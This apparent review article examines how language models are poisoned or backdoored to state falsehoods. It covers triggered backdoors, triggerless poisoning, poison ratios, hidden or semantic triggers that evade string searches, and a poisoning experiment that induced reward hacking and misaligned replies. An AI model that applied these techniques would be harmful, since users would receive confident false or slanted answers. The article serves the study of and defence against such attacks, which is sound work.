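# Triggered backdoors and triggerless poisoning as ways to implant false beliefs in language models

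## What separates a triggered falsehood from a changed default belief

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a fragment of a word). Its predictions depend on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets these weights using an enormous body of text, most of it copied from the public web, so anyone who can get text into that body has some influence over the model. In data poisoning, an attacker deliberately adds or alters training text so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The attacker may want it to produce gibberish, harmful advice, or false statements written as confidently as true ones.

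In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) planted the false claim that California is larger than Texas in the training data of a seven-billion-parameter model. When a user asked whether Texas has the greater area, the finished chatbot said no and gave incorrect areas for both states, 121,500 square miles for Texas and 126,500 for California. The question contained nothing unusual, so any other user who asked it was liable to get the same reply.

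The same falsehood could be planted in a second copy of that model with a trigger. This copy would say that Texas is larger than California unless the prompt contained a particular string the attacker had chosen beforehand, in which case it would say that California is larger. This example is hypothetical, since Zhang and colleagues published the Texas example only without a trigger.

The string is a trigger, a feature of the prompt that switches the implanted behaviour on. The twin has a triggered backdoor, a behaviour that appears when the trigger is present and not otherwise. The published model is a case of triggerless poisoning, which changes what a model says on a topic for every user, with no activating cue in the prompt. Tian and Rizoiu (2026) use the title of their paper, *Misinformation Without Triggers*, as a name for the same method. Triggerless poisoning changes the model's default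 belief, which is the answer it prefers among competing answers when the prompt contains no special cue. "Belief" here means a measured preference and implies nothing about mental states.

Experiments with triggers seldom implant a fact. Three of the four attacks that Zhang and colleagues tried had a trigger, and those three implanted gibberish, repetition of the user's prompt and compliance with harmful requests. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) comes closer to the Texas twin. Khilar fine-tuned small open models (trained them further on a narrow set of examples) to name the capitals of countries, even when the user suggests a wrong city. In a fraction of the examples, Khilar put a short phrase before the question and changed the answer to agree with the user. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and guesses Quito, the model answers Lima, but it agrees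 with Quito when the phrase is present. Strictly, this implants a habit of agreement and no particular falsehood.

Khilar reports an attack success rate and a clean accuracy for each such model. The attack success rate is the share of test prompts that produce the implanted behaviour. For a backdoor, these prompts all contain the trigger, and a working backdoor brings the rate near 1.00. Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers when the trigger is absent, and it stayed at its earlier level of about 0.88.

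### Where outside text enters training

Developers train current models in stages. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open family of models, describes these stages. The model first learns to predict the next token in very large text collections, which is called pretraining. Midtraining continues this on a smaller, more selective mixture, and a further stage trains the model to handle long documents. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant through supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, preference tuning on pairs of better and worse replies, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs.

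The training stages use very different amounts of data. For the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports 5.93 trillion tokens for pretraining, 150 billion for midtraining and long-document training combined, and 45 billion for post-training. Post-training accounts for less than one per cent of the total.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) traces how an outsider's text gets from a web page into pretraining data. The page has to accept text from strangers, a crawler has to save the page, the software that extracts plain text has to keep the outsider's text, and the filters have to let it pass. Everything after the crawl (extraction, filtering, the removal of duplicates, sometimes rewriting) is called data curation. An attacker controls almost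 none of it and cannot know which pages will end up in the collection.

Post-training data is smaller and developers watch it more closely, but outsiders write some of it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the make-up of the Olmo 3 post-training data, and 302,406 of roughly 2.1 million supervised examples (about one in seven) come from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between real users and a chatbot. Companies also buy examples from outside contractors, and an attacker could become one, although *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) notes that researchers have studied less well how practical this route is.

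In continual pretraining, a developer keeps an existing model up to date by training it on newer or specialised text, using the same next-token method as in its original pretraining. *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2026) studies poisoning in this setting, where the model has already learned the correct fact and the false text has to displace it.

The amount of poison can be reported as a poison count, the absolute number of poisoned documents or examples, or as a poison share, the poisoned text as a fraction of some stated body of text. Shares are hard to compare across papers because that body of text differs. Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1 per cent of everything the model saw in pretraining. Churina and colleagues vary the share from 10 to 100 per cent of a corpus that contains only true and false versions of the targeted facts. A 50 per cent share of that corpus could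 be a tiny fraction of all the text a model sees in pretraining.

### Poisoning, editing and retrieval

A chatbot can give a false answer about Texas even if none of its training text was poisoned. The model gives answer y to prompt x with probability p(y | x), and an attacker can change either the function p or the prompt x.

Model editing changes p directly, by computing a small change to chosen weights and applying it without retraining. *BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) formally states the usual aim, which is for the edited model to give the new answers for prompts in a chosen set and the original model's answers for all others. The usual technique treats certain layers as a store of keys and values. The model's internal representation of "CEO of Apple" acts as a key, the layer returns a value that leads to "Tim Cook", and the edit changes the layer so that the same key returns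 a different value. *BadEdit* extends this to triggers, including on a fact-checking task, so editing can produce a triggered backdoor as well as a changed default. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) studies plain misinformation inserted by editing.

Users may be unable to tell an edited model from a poisoned one, but the attacks have very different requirements. An attacker who edits a model needs its weights and must then get somebody to use the altered copy, while one who poisons the training data only needs to place text where a developer will collect it, and can then wait.

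Retrieval changes x and leaves p unchanged. Many chatbots search the web or a document store while they answer, and add what they find to the prompt. If a page claims that California is larger, the model may repeat the claim without any change to its weights. Tian and Rizoiu report that Amazon opened an inquiry in November 2020 after its assistant Alexa gave antisemitic and anti-Muslim answers drawn from misleading online sources. The fault lay in the selection of sources. Removing or blocking such a page stops the false answer at once, but deleting a page does not change a model that has already trained on it.

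Usage of the term "poisoning" varies. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) also applies it to tampering with a retrieval collection, though it lists retrieval as a separate stage with its own defences. Retrieval and training can also both affect a single answer, since a retrieved page may happen to contain the trigger for a backdoor implanted during training.

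### Belief as a difference of log-likelihoods

Churina and colleagues give the default belief a number. Take a prompt x, a true answer y+ and a plausible false answer y−, and compute

Δ(x) = log p(y+ | x) − log p(y− | x).

A positive Δ(x) means that the model gives the true answer a higher probability than the false one, and a negative Δ(x) means the reverse. If an answer has several tokens, log p(y | x) is the sum of their log-probabilities, each conditional on the prompt and the preceding answer tokens. The sum does not include the prompt's own tokens. With natural logarithms, Δ(x) is measured in nats, and a difference of one nat means that one answer is about 2.7 times as probable as the other.

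To define both kinds of attack exactly, let x be any ordinary prompt on the topic, and let t(x) be the same prompt with the trigger added. Assume that an unpoisoned model gets the fact right, so its Δ is positive on all of these prompts.

- Triggered backdoor: Δ(x) stays positive and Δ(t(x)) is negative.
- Triggerless poisoning: Δ(x) is negative across the topic.

The assumption about the unpoisoned model matters because models get many facts wrong even without an attack. Work on classifiers, programs that only sort texts into categories, includes a comparison with an unpoisoned model in the definition of a backdoor. In *Kallima* (2022), a backdoored classifier must give the attacker's label to inputs with the trigger and agree with a cleanly trained reference model on inputs without it.

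Here is the Texas question with invented probabilities. The answers are single words, and the remaining probability goes to other replies.

| Model | Prompt | Texas | California | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpoisoned | plain question | 0.90 | 0.05 | +2.89 |
| Unpoisoned | question with the string | 0.89 | 0.05 | +2.88 |
| Triggered backdoor | plain question | 0.88 | 0.06 | +2.69 |
| Triggered backdoor | question with the string | 0.04 | 0.92 | −3.14 |
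| Triggerless poisoning | plain question | 0.30 | 0.60 | −0.69 |
| Triggerless poisoning | question with the string | 0.31 | 0.59 | −0.64 |

Adding the string moves the backdoored model by about 5.8 nats and barely moves the other two. Someone who tests only with the plain question would see +2.69 for the backdoored model and +2.89 for the healthy one, and would have no reason to suspect a problem. The same question exposes the triggerless poisoning immediately, if the tester thinks to ask about Texas.

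A sum of log-probabilities falls with every extra token, so it favours short answers. Suppose the true answer has two tokens, each with probability 0.5, and the false answer has one token with probability 0.3. The false answer has the higher sum (−1.20 against −1.39), but the true answer has the higher average per token (−0.69 against −1.20). Churina and colleagues use the sum, which has little effect on their results because few of their answers are longer than one token, and for those few, scoring the first token leads to the same conclusion as scoring the whole answer. Tian and Rizoiu use the average. Graf and colleagues, who test preferences between rival brands, avoid most of the problem by comparing two completions that are identical except that the brand names are swapped.

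Looking only at the sign of the margin also hides how much the margin shrank. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model of half a billion weights on 500 false statements for each targeted capital city. On the facts where the model still favoured the true capital, the average margin in its favour fell from 18.4 nats per token to 0.15. On the facts where it now favoured the false capital, the margin fell from 16.4 to −0.30. Judged by sign alone, the first group is unharmed, even though the odds per token in favour of the true capital fell from roughly a hundred million to one down to 1.2 to one.

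Δ compares two named candidates. As Tian and Rizoiu point out, it is not the probability that a model will state the falsehood. If the true answer has probability 0.002 and the false one 0.004, the false one is more likely of the two, but the model will nearly always say something else. Churina and colleagues therefore also sort a model's written answers into correct, poisoned and ambiguous, where ambiguous answers match neither candidate.

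### From a rare string to a whole topic

Under both definitions, the model gives the false answer whenever the prompt meets some condition. The definitions differ in how broad that condition is, which one can think of as the share of ordinary prompts on the topic that meet it.

Practically nobody types a rare string by accident, so a trigger of this kind works only when somebody who knows it puts it in the prompt. If the trigger is a common phrase, people who don't know about it will also set it off, and the model may learn a broader condition than the exact phrase in its training data. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), paraphrases of a natural-language trigger also set off the implanted behaviour, which was harmful replies rather than a false fact. A trigger can also be a first name, as in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), where "Michael" in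 the prompt made a model answer in German.

The distinction is less clear when the trigger is the name of the person under discussion. *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (2023) describes a model that answers normally until the conversation turns to Joe Biden, whom it then portrays negatively. The attack implants a sentiment rather than a definite false claim, and the paper classes it as a backdoor. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) also uses the term, but distinguishes syntactic triggers, which are specific tokens, from semantic triggers, which are meanings, such as the fact that a prompt concerns a certain politician or company.

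For a user who wants to know about Biden, though, a semantic trigger of this sort is hardly a trigger, because every way of asking the question includes it. It seems right to draw the boundary at whether the question can be asked without the trigger, and the trigger's frequency is a poor guide to that. The name Michael is common, but it has nothing to do with the area of Texas, so a tester can always ask for the area with and without the name and compare the answers. When the trigger is the topic itself, the clean prompt x and the triggered prompt t(x) are the same, and the backdoor is effectively a changed default belief.

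### An older meaning of "triggerless"

Earlier papers on classifiers use "triggerless backdoor" for something else. In *Triggerless Backdoor Attack for NLP Tasks with Clean Labels* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2021), the attacker chooses one test sentence in advance and tries to make the classifier mislabel it. The attacker poisons the training data with correctly labelled sentences that are close to the chosen one in the classifier's internal representation but belong to the other category. After training, the classifier mislabels the chosen sentence even though nobody has altered it. "Triggerless" there means that the attacker adds no artificial cue to the input. The attack targets a single sentence, so it is at the opposite end of the scale from a falsehood told to everyone who asks.

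*Don't Trigger Me! A Triggerless Backdoor Attack Against Deep Neural Networks* (2020) uses the term even more broadly. Its backdoor activates when the network, which randomly switches off some of its units while making predictions, happens to switch off the ones the attacker picked. The attack involves no poisoned data and no change to the input, but because activation depends on chance, the attacker may have to send the same query many times.

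## How a model learns to state a falsehood only when a trigger is present

Training adjusts a model's weights in many small steps, each of which makes the text in the current examples slightly more probable. To plant a triggered falsehood, an attacker supplies examples in which the trigger precedes the false answer. These are mixed with clean examples, in which similar prompts without the trigger lead to normal answers. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes this as training on the union of a clean dataset and a poisoned one, where a function g(x, t) applies the trigger t to an ordinary prompt x. Because prompts that differ mainly in the trigger are paired with different answers, training favours changes that make the answer depend on the trigger, even though nothing in the data labels it as special.

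A toy version of the Texas attack has two weights, a task weight and a trigger weight. Let z be the log-odds of "California" against "Texas" (the previous section's Δ with its sign reversed). On a plain question z equals the task weight, and when the trigger is present it equals the sum of the two weights. Both weights start at zero, so the model at first gives the two answers equal probability. A poisoned example raises both weights by the probability that the model still gives to "Texas". A clean example lowers only the task weight, by the probability that the model gives to "California".

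Suppose each round of training contains one example with the trigger and one without it. In the first round, the two changes to the task weight, +0.5 and −0.5, cancel, while the trigger weight rises by 0.5. After the second round, the task weight is −0.12 and the trigger weight is 0.88. The model then gives "California" a probability of 0.68 with the trigger and 0.47 without it, and further rounds widen the gap.

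Without clean examples, the weights on the trigger and the question rise together, because every poisoned example contains both. After two rounds, both weights are 0.77, and the model gives "California" a probability of 0.82 with the trigger and 0.68 without it. The attacker wanted a backdoor but has largely changed the model's default belief instead.

A real network spreads these two contributions over many weights. Khilar found that training on poisoned examples changes the early layers in a way that affects the trigger's tokens unusually strongly. When Khilar restored all the weights that showed this trace to their original values, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. In a 32-layer model, the backdoor needed the first eight layers as a whole but did not depend on any single group of four adjacent layers. The network seems to detect the trigger early and in several places.

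### When clean data strengthens the poison

*Homeopathic Learning* found cases where a poison had almost no effect until the researchers added clean data, which one would expect to dilute the poison or, at worst, leave it as strong as before. In the main experiment, they implanted a language switch. They instructed a teacher model, Qwen3-8B (an open model with eight billion weights), to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for prompts that contained the name Michael. They kept only lists of integers, so the training examples contained no German words. The student was a second copy of Qwen3-8B without the instructions. Training a copy of a model on such output can pass on a trait that the output does not visibly contain, an effect known as subliminal learning.

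After training on 5,000 poisoned lists alone, the student never responded in German. The researchers then added lists that the uninstructed model had written for other names or for no name. With 100,000 of these clean lists, the student responded in German to 72.0 per cent of chat prompts that mentioned Michael, such as a request for a short story. It did so for none of the control prompts, which contained two other names from the training data, two names absent from it, or no name.

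Longer training does not account for the difference. The rate stayed at zero when the student trained on the same 5,000 lists for as many steps as the largest mixture took, and training on 100,000 poisoned lists without clean ones produced a rate of at most 4.0 per cent. In the smaller model Gemma-3-4b-it, the rate rose from zero to 98.7 per cent as the researchers added clean data.

The researchers also fixed the size of the fine-tuning set at 30,000 examples and varied the share that was poisoned. The rate of German answers was zero with no poison, reached 58.7 per cent when 30 per cent of the set was poisoned, and returned to zero when all of it was. A second, independent set of runs gave a rate of only 36.7 per cent at the same share and peaked when 35 per cent of the examples were poisoned. The rise and fall therefore seems reliable, but the height and exact position of the peak are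 uncertain.

The effect depends on the trigger. When the researchers removed the names from all examples in nine settings, German answers disappeared in all nine, including those where the rate had been above 90 per cent. The effect also depends on clean data that resembles the poison. Replacing all of the clean number lists with general instructions and answers reduced the rate to zero. Replacing half of them lowered it from 33.6 per cent to 28.4 or 10.4 per cent, depending on where the answers came from.

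Adding clean data does not make up for having too few poisoned examples. With 100,000 clean lists, 400 poisoned ones had no effect on Qwen3-8B, while 500 produced German in 18.0 per cent of triggered answers at the end of training. The threshold appears to depend on batch size, since the trait first appeared at around one poisoned example per batch. With 500 poisoned lists, adding still more clean data weakened the backdoor. Work on pretraining, by contrast, found that about 250 poisoned documents sufficed regardless of the amount of clean data.

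### Bird names, digits and reward hacking

Subliminal learning is an unusual special case, so *Homeopathic Learning* repeats the test without a teacher. It draws on an experiment by Betley and colleagues (2025), who trained GPT-4.1 to name bird species using obsolete names from an 1838 book. *Homeopathic Learning* reports that this gave the model a broad nineteenth-century persona, but that the effect was much weaker in open models. The new experiment put "Michael" before 600 such requests. With this poison alone, at most 10.0 per cent of replies to requests with "Michael" showed the persona. Adding 20,000 requests with other names in place of "Michael", answered with current bird names, raised the rate to 71.9 per cent for Qwen3-8B and 77.3 per cent for Gemma-3-4b-it. The rate stayed low for requests with other names.

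These percentages are probably too high, because the judge, another language model, was lenient. A person checked 220 Gemma replies that the judge had marked as nineteenth-century in a related set of runs, and found a coherent persona in only 55.5 per cent of them.

The researchers also trained a small image classifier on handwritten digits. The poisoned digits were 0s to 4s with a white patch in one corner and the false label 7, and the training set also held correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s. After training with 500 poisoned digits, the network classified 9.8 per cent of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7. Adding 9,000 clean digits from 0 to 4 raised this rate to 60.5 per cent, and without the patch the error rate was at most 0.3 per cent. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered the rate to 6.2 per cent, so the quantity of data did not cause the rise.

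However, the network nearly always answered 7 on patched digits from 0 to 4, where it had seen the poison, with or without the clean data. The clean data changed how much the patch affected other inputs.

The effect on harmful behaviour was smaller. Here the poisoned examples showed reward hacking (satisfying the letter of a test while ignoring its purpose) and came with a system prompt, or standing instructions placed before the conversation, that asked for it. When the model was trained on the poison alone, 6.7 per cent of its replies to unrelated questions under that system prompt were misaligned, meaning broadly harmful in intent, compared with 4.3 per cent for the untrained model. When poison made up 20 per cent of a training set of the same size, the rate was 15.7 per cent under that system prompt and 4.5 per cent under an ordinary one.

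All the language-model experiments fine-tuned one of two small models, nearly always by training small add-on matrices while leaving the original weights fixed. Nobody has yet shown the effect in pretraining or by fully fine-tuning a larger model.

### The regression model

*Homeopathic Learning* explains the effect with ridge regression, a method of fitting a line that penalises large coefficients. The fit divides the trait into a contribution from the task, b_task, and one from the trigger, b_trigger. Poisoned examples contain both the task and the trigger, and they show the trait. Clean examples contain only the task and do not show it. The fit minimises the squared errors plus a penalty of

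a · b_task² + c · b_trigger².

The penalty discourages large departures from the original network. In effect, it adds imaginary examples without the trait, where *a* is the number that show only the task and *c* is the number that show only the trigger. Under the model's assumptions, the network represents the task much more strongly than the trigger, because the task fills the whole prompt and the trigger is a single name. A small change in the task's coefficient is therefore enough to produce the trait, so *a* is much smaller than *c*.

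With n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, the share of the trait that the fit attributes to the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)),

where q runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean examples match the poisoned ones. A chat prompt that mentions Michael contains the trigger but not the number task, so the student shows only the trigger's contribution there, and that is L.

This example uses a = 1, c = 10, 40 poisoned examples and a perfect match (q = 1). Setting the derivatives to zero also gives the task's contribution, L · c/(a + q·n_c).

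| Clean examples | Contribution of the trigger (L) | Contribution of the task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/(1 + 0.25 + 10) = 0.09 | 0.89 |
| 9 | 1/(1 + 0.25 + 1) = 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 99 | 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.1) = 0.74 | 0.07 |

In the first row, the student has learned nearly the whole trait but tied it to the number task, so a tester who uses chat prompts will not see it. Each clean example is evidence that the task alone does not produce the trait, so the fit attributes more of the trait to the trigger. With 40 poisoned examples, c/n_p is 0.25, so L cannot exceed 0.80 even with unlimited clean data. Poorly matched clean data raises L less. For example, 36 examples with q = 0.25 have the same effect as nine perfectly matched ones, and unrelated data (q = 0) has no effect.

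The formula also reproduces the rise and fall when the total number of examples is fixed. With 50 examples, L is 0.09 when all 50 are poisoned, 0.56 when 25 are, 0.31 when five are, and zero when none is. For a large training set, the peak lies at a poison share of √q/(1 + √q), which is one half for a perfect match. A peak at 30 per cent, as in the German experiment, would require q to be about 0.18. That is low for clean lists so similar to the poisoned ones, although three runs per setting do not locate the peak very precisely.

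Measurements of the models' internal states fit the account better. The researchers measured how far two students had shifted from the original model on chat prompts, and compared this with the shift of 736 that an explicit instruction to speak German produces. The student trained only on poisoned lists had moved towards German by 100 on prompts with Michael and 51 on prompts with other names, too little to change its language. The student trained on the mixture had moved towards German by 600 on prompts with Michael and hardly at all on prompts with other names.

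The explanatory model does not account for some results. It predicts that poison alone will never transmit the trait to chat prompts, but training on 200,000 poisoned lists without clean data made Gemma-3-4b-it answer Michael in German every time. It also omits the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight changes, although the student never answered in German when trained with plain gradient descent instead of the usual adaptive method.

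### What can serve as a trigger

The regression model treats the trigger as just a feature, and in principle any property of the prompt that the network represents can serve as one. A rare string is the simplest case because clean text almost never contains it. The language model may still learn a looser condition than the attacker intended. In the reward-hacking experiment, a system prompt that resembled the trigger produced misaligned replies in 9.5 per cent of cases, against 15.7 per cent for the real trigger. According to *Homeopathic Learning*, some earlier attacks countered this by adding examples that pair part of the trigger with a normal answer.

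Names also work as triggers, but some work better than others. One student model learned five languages at once, each tied to a name that people associate with that language, although its "Swahili" was repetitive text. With five common American names as triggers, it learned only German and French. A trigger may be easier to learn when the model already connects it with the behaviour.

The trigger can also be a style. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for backdoor defences, includes a trigger that is a prompt written in the slang of a particular generation. No single word activates it, so a defender who searches for suspicious strings will find little.

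He, Jiang and colleagues, in *Watch Out for Your Guidance on Generation!*, used generation conditions as triggers. These are requests about the form of the answer, such as a limit on its length. Ordinary users often make such requests, so the attacker does not need to insert anything into the prompt. The backdoor made the model either comply with harmful requests or reason and write worse, and the attack reached a success rate of 94.3 per cent on GPT-3.5-turbo.

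Researchers have used topics and named entities as triggers since at least 2020. In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) added 50 poisoned examples to the training set of a program that classifies texts as positive or negative. The program then frequently predicted "positive" for texts that contained "James Bond". The researchers also made a translation system translate "iced coffee" as "hot coffee".

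*Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (2023) applied the idea to chatbots with the Biden attack described earlier. When asked about the chosen topic, the model responds as if the user had added an instruction, such as to describe Biden negatively. The poisoned examples pair ordinary questions on the topic with slanted answers but don't include the instruction, so the model has to infer it.

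Fifty-two poisoned examples, 0.1 per cent of the fine-tuning set, raised the share of negative answers about Biden from zero to 40 per cent. At a poison share of 1 per cent, negative answers about OpenAI rose from 6 to 72 per cent, but those about abortion rose only from 10 to 32 per cent. The paper suggests that pretraining contains much more text on abortion, which makes the model's existing attitude harder to override. The attack had little effect on neighbouring topics. In a version that inserted a harmless line into Python programs, the line appeared in 39.6 per cent of Python answers and 3.0 per cent of Java answers. According to a footnote, "targeted poisoning" is the stricter name for this kind of attack, which is consistent with the distinction drawn earlier.

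A trigger can work without appearing in the training data. Wallace and colleagues built poisoned examples that never mentioned the trigger phrase. One backdoor in *ToxScreen* responds to the name Joe Biden, although that name never appears in the data that implanted it. The model generalised to the name from other examples, and a search of the training data for the trigger would find nothing.

### How well a trigger can confine a false fact

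Few of these experiments touch on facts at all, and the table sorts them by what they implanted.

| Experiment | Trigger | Implanted behaviour | Nearest thing to a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Homeopathic Learning* | name, system prompt or image patch | language, persona, misaligned replies, wrong digit | a mislabelled digit |
| He and colleagues | request about the form of the answer | harmful or poor answers | none |
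| Virtual Prompt Injection | topic | sentiment, inserted code | slanted descriptions |
| Wallace and colleagues | phrase | sentiment, mistranslation | "iced coffee" as "hot coffee" |
| Khilar | phrase | agreement with the user | whatever wrong answer the user suggests |

None of these models has learned a specific false fact about the world that it states only when a trigger is present. The results may not carry over directly to false facts, because the German experiment tested the student on chat prompts that did not contain the number task. A question about the area of Texas is the same question that the poisoned examples contained. Under the regression model, a plain question therefore brings out the task's contribution, and a triggered question brings out both contributions.

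In the small example above, the pull towards the falsehood without any clean data would be 0.89 on the plain question and 0.98 on the triggered one, so the attacker would have changed the default belief. Adding 99 clean examples would reduce the pull to 0.07 on the plain question but only to 0.81 on the triggered one, which is a backdoor. This extends the regression model to a case that the original experiments did not test, but some other results from those experiments show the same pattern.

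In one of those experiments, training on 1,500 examples of risky financial advice without a trigger made Qwen3-8B misaligned in 19 to 25 per cent of its answers to general questions. The researchers then trained with the same number of risky examples, using a system prompt as the trigger, and added 30,000 ordinary examples. The misalignment rate was 49 to 54 per cent with the trigger and 3 to 5 per cent without it, the latter being about the same as for the original model. According to *Homeopathic Learning*, Betley and colleagues likewise found that 90 poisoned examples gave a model a persona that appeared with or without the trigger, and that adding 3,000 benign examples restricted the persona to triggered prompts.

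The closest evidence on facts comes from a project with no attacker. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, wanted one model to accept any claim placed in a special tag in its prompt, because such a model would be useful in safety tests. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on synthetic articles about many invented facts, each article preceded by its fact in the tag. As the equivalent of clean data, they mixed in ordinary instructions, some with no tag, with answers from the original model.

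They then placed new false facts in the tag and counted the responses that acted on the fact without mentioning where it came from. On simple questions, this belief rate rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. When a user objected twice and cited authoritative sources, the tagged model gave up its claim more often than models trained on one fact each.

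The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, determined whether the model believed the falsehoods only when the tag was present. Sutradhar and Roger tried three rates, and all three produced the same level of belief within 64 steps when the prompt included the tag with the false fact. Without the tag, belief stayed at the original model's level only at the lowest rate. At two and four times that rate, the model accepted the false fact even though the prompt no longer stated it, so the fact must have come from the model's weights. A poisoner normally can't control the learning rate, so the same poisoned text might give one developer a model that believes the falsehood only when the trigger is present, and another developer a model that believes it by default.

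This still differs from a triggered falsehood because the tag states the false claim outright, so a model can succeed by relying on the tag. A backdoor trigger would have to elicit a claim that the prompt does not contain. The leak at higher learning rates is more informative about poisoning because it concerns facts the model had stored.

Putting a marker on false text does not limit the falsehood to prompts containing that marker either. *Believe It or Not* (2025) trained models on synthetic documents that presented false facts as true, each with a disclaimer at the top saying the content was false. The disclaimers weakened belief in outlandish claims but had little or no effect on plausible ones. Under the regression model, the reason may be that if the disclaimer always accompanies the claim, and no matching documents without it state the truth, the model can fit the data without making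 the claim depend on the disclaimer.

For a widely discussed fact such as the area of Texas, many web pages give the correct answer without the trigger, which helps the model learn to state the falsehood only when the trigger is present. An obscure claim may appear only in the attacker's text. Unless that text also included truthful examples without the trigger, the model would probably give the false answer even when the trigger was absent, and anyone who asked the question could see it.

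## How repeated false statements change a model's default answer

Triggerless poisoning works because the false texts have only their topic in common. During training, the network associates the false answer with whatever distinguishes the texts that contain it. If false pages about Texas look like true ones, the network can associate the falsehood only with the topic, so it affects the answers to every question about Texas.

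Training changes the default answer one prediction at a time. When a text states that California is the larger state, the training step makes "California" more probable in that position and "Texas" less probable. A text that states the true fact has the opposite effect. In the previous section's toy model without the trigger weight, each statement shifts the log-odds by the probability that the model still gives to the opposite answer.

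Suppose the model knows the fact and gives the false answer "California" a probability of 0.05. A false statement then raises the log-odds of "California" by 0.95, while a true one lowers them by only 0.05 because the model already predicted it almost perfectly. Four consecutive false statements raise the probability of "California" to 0.12, 0.25, 0.41 and 0.56, so the default answer changes after the fourth.

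True statements gain force as the model drifts away from them. If s is the share of statements about the fact that are false, and p is the probability of "California", the two effects balance when

s(1 − p) = (1 − s)p,

which gives p = s. With one false statement in ten, the model settles at a probability of 0.10 for the falsehood, and its preferred answer changes only if more than half of the statements are false. The important quantity is therefore the ratio of false to true statements about the fact, which also bears on how much poison an attacker needs.

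The correct pages from the original training data determine the model's starting point in continual pretraining, but if the new text omits them, they no longer counteract the false statements.

### False and true statements in competition

Churina and colleagues tested this competition in continual pretraining. They took the idea, only as an analogy, from the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to accept a false statement more readily after hearing it repeatedly. They chose widely known and undisputed facts, such as the capital of France, the atomic number of gold and the square root of 49, and paired each with a plausible false answer (Marseille instead of Paris). They then produced texts with the true and false versions in five styles, ranging from social media posts to academic prose.

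To limit costs, the researchers used only 52 of their 212 facts. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights only on texts about these facts, and varied the share of false texts. They asked about each fact in ten formats, including direct, fill-in-the-blank and multiple-choice questions, so that a model could not succeed by completing one memorised sentence.

| False share of the corpus | Answers that matched the falsehood | Average first-token Δ, 3B model |
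|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% | +3 to +4 |
| 50% | 27–33% | −1.5 |
| 90% | over 55% | −4.5 |
| 100% | over 55% | −7.3 |

The last column gives Δ at the end of training, computed from the first token of each answer. Between 25 and 35 per cent of the written answers matched neither candidate, so the false answer peaked at about 64 per cent even when the corpus contained only the falsehood.

An early version of the paper reported higher rates (21 to 28 per cent at the lowest share, mostly above 60 per cent at one half, and 79 to 91 per cent beyond that), so the trend is more reliable than the exact values. At the smallest dose tested, one in ten texts about the facts in question was false, and most answers remained correct, although the early version's abstract states that "even minimal exposure" has a lasting effect.

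At a false share of 10 per cent, the 3B model gave 8 per cent false answers, 64 per cent correct and 28 per cent ambiguous. Among the answers that matched either candidate, 11 per cent were therefore false, close to the toy model's prediction of 10 per cent. The agreement may be partly luck, because the toy model predicts a small chance of error on every fact, while Churina and colleagues suspect that the 3B model switched completely to the false answer on a few facts and kept the correct answer on the rest.

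A model's answers about individual facts tended to flip suddenly, from true at one saved checkpoint to false at the next, often after around 1,000 training steps (about a million tokens at the stated 1,024 tokens per step). Churina and colleagues interpret this to mean that the false association stays latent until it reaches a threshold, then quickly takes over.

A smooth change inside the model could also produce a sudden switch in its answers. In the toy model, the log-odds rise steadily, but the more probable answer switches in a single step. When the 3B model was trained on false text alone, its average first-token Δ was +0.5 after 100 steps, −4.8 after 1,161 and −7.3 after 11,610. Most of the change came in the first tenth of training, but three internal measurements are too few to show whether the drop was abrupt or fast but smooth.

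Larger models were not consistently more resistant to false statements. The kind of fact mattered more than model size, and answers about common facts shifted further than answers about specialised ones. Some questions also ranked among the most or least reliable at nearly every model size, share of false statements and learning rate.

### Where in the network the answer changes

A language model passes its representation of the prompt through a stack of layers and predicts the next token from the output of the last one. Churina and colleagues used the logit lens to see what the model would have predicted from earlier layers. This method converts the representation after a given layer into scores for the next token, as if that layer were the last.

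An early and a late checkpoint of the same model were compared on the question of which land animal is fastest, for which the poisoned answer was "tiger". In both checkpoints, the scores favoured "cheetah" through the first 24 of the 36 layers. The late checkpoint's score then reversed, crossing zero around layer 28 and ending at −11.5, while the early checkpoint's ended at +4.5. The pattern differed for other facts, and in one case the score for "okapi" had already overtaken that for "zebra" by layer 9. On average over the 52 facts, though, the reversal was concentrated in layers 25 to 36 whenever at least half of the corpus was false.

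Churina and colleagues suggest that the model still retrieves the correct fact and loses it just before answering, but the averages only weakly support this. Even in the early checkpoint, the middle layers barely favoured the true answer (at most +0.54), so there was little sign of knowledge there to lose. If a network generally forms its answer in the late layers, any change of answer will show up there, whatever caused it. The early checkpoint is also an unreliable baseline, because some models already gave false answers after 100 steps. One of them named the Lusitania, not the Titanic, as the supposedly unsinkable ship that sank on its maiden voyage in 1912.

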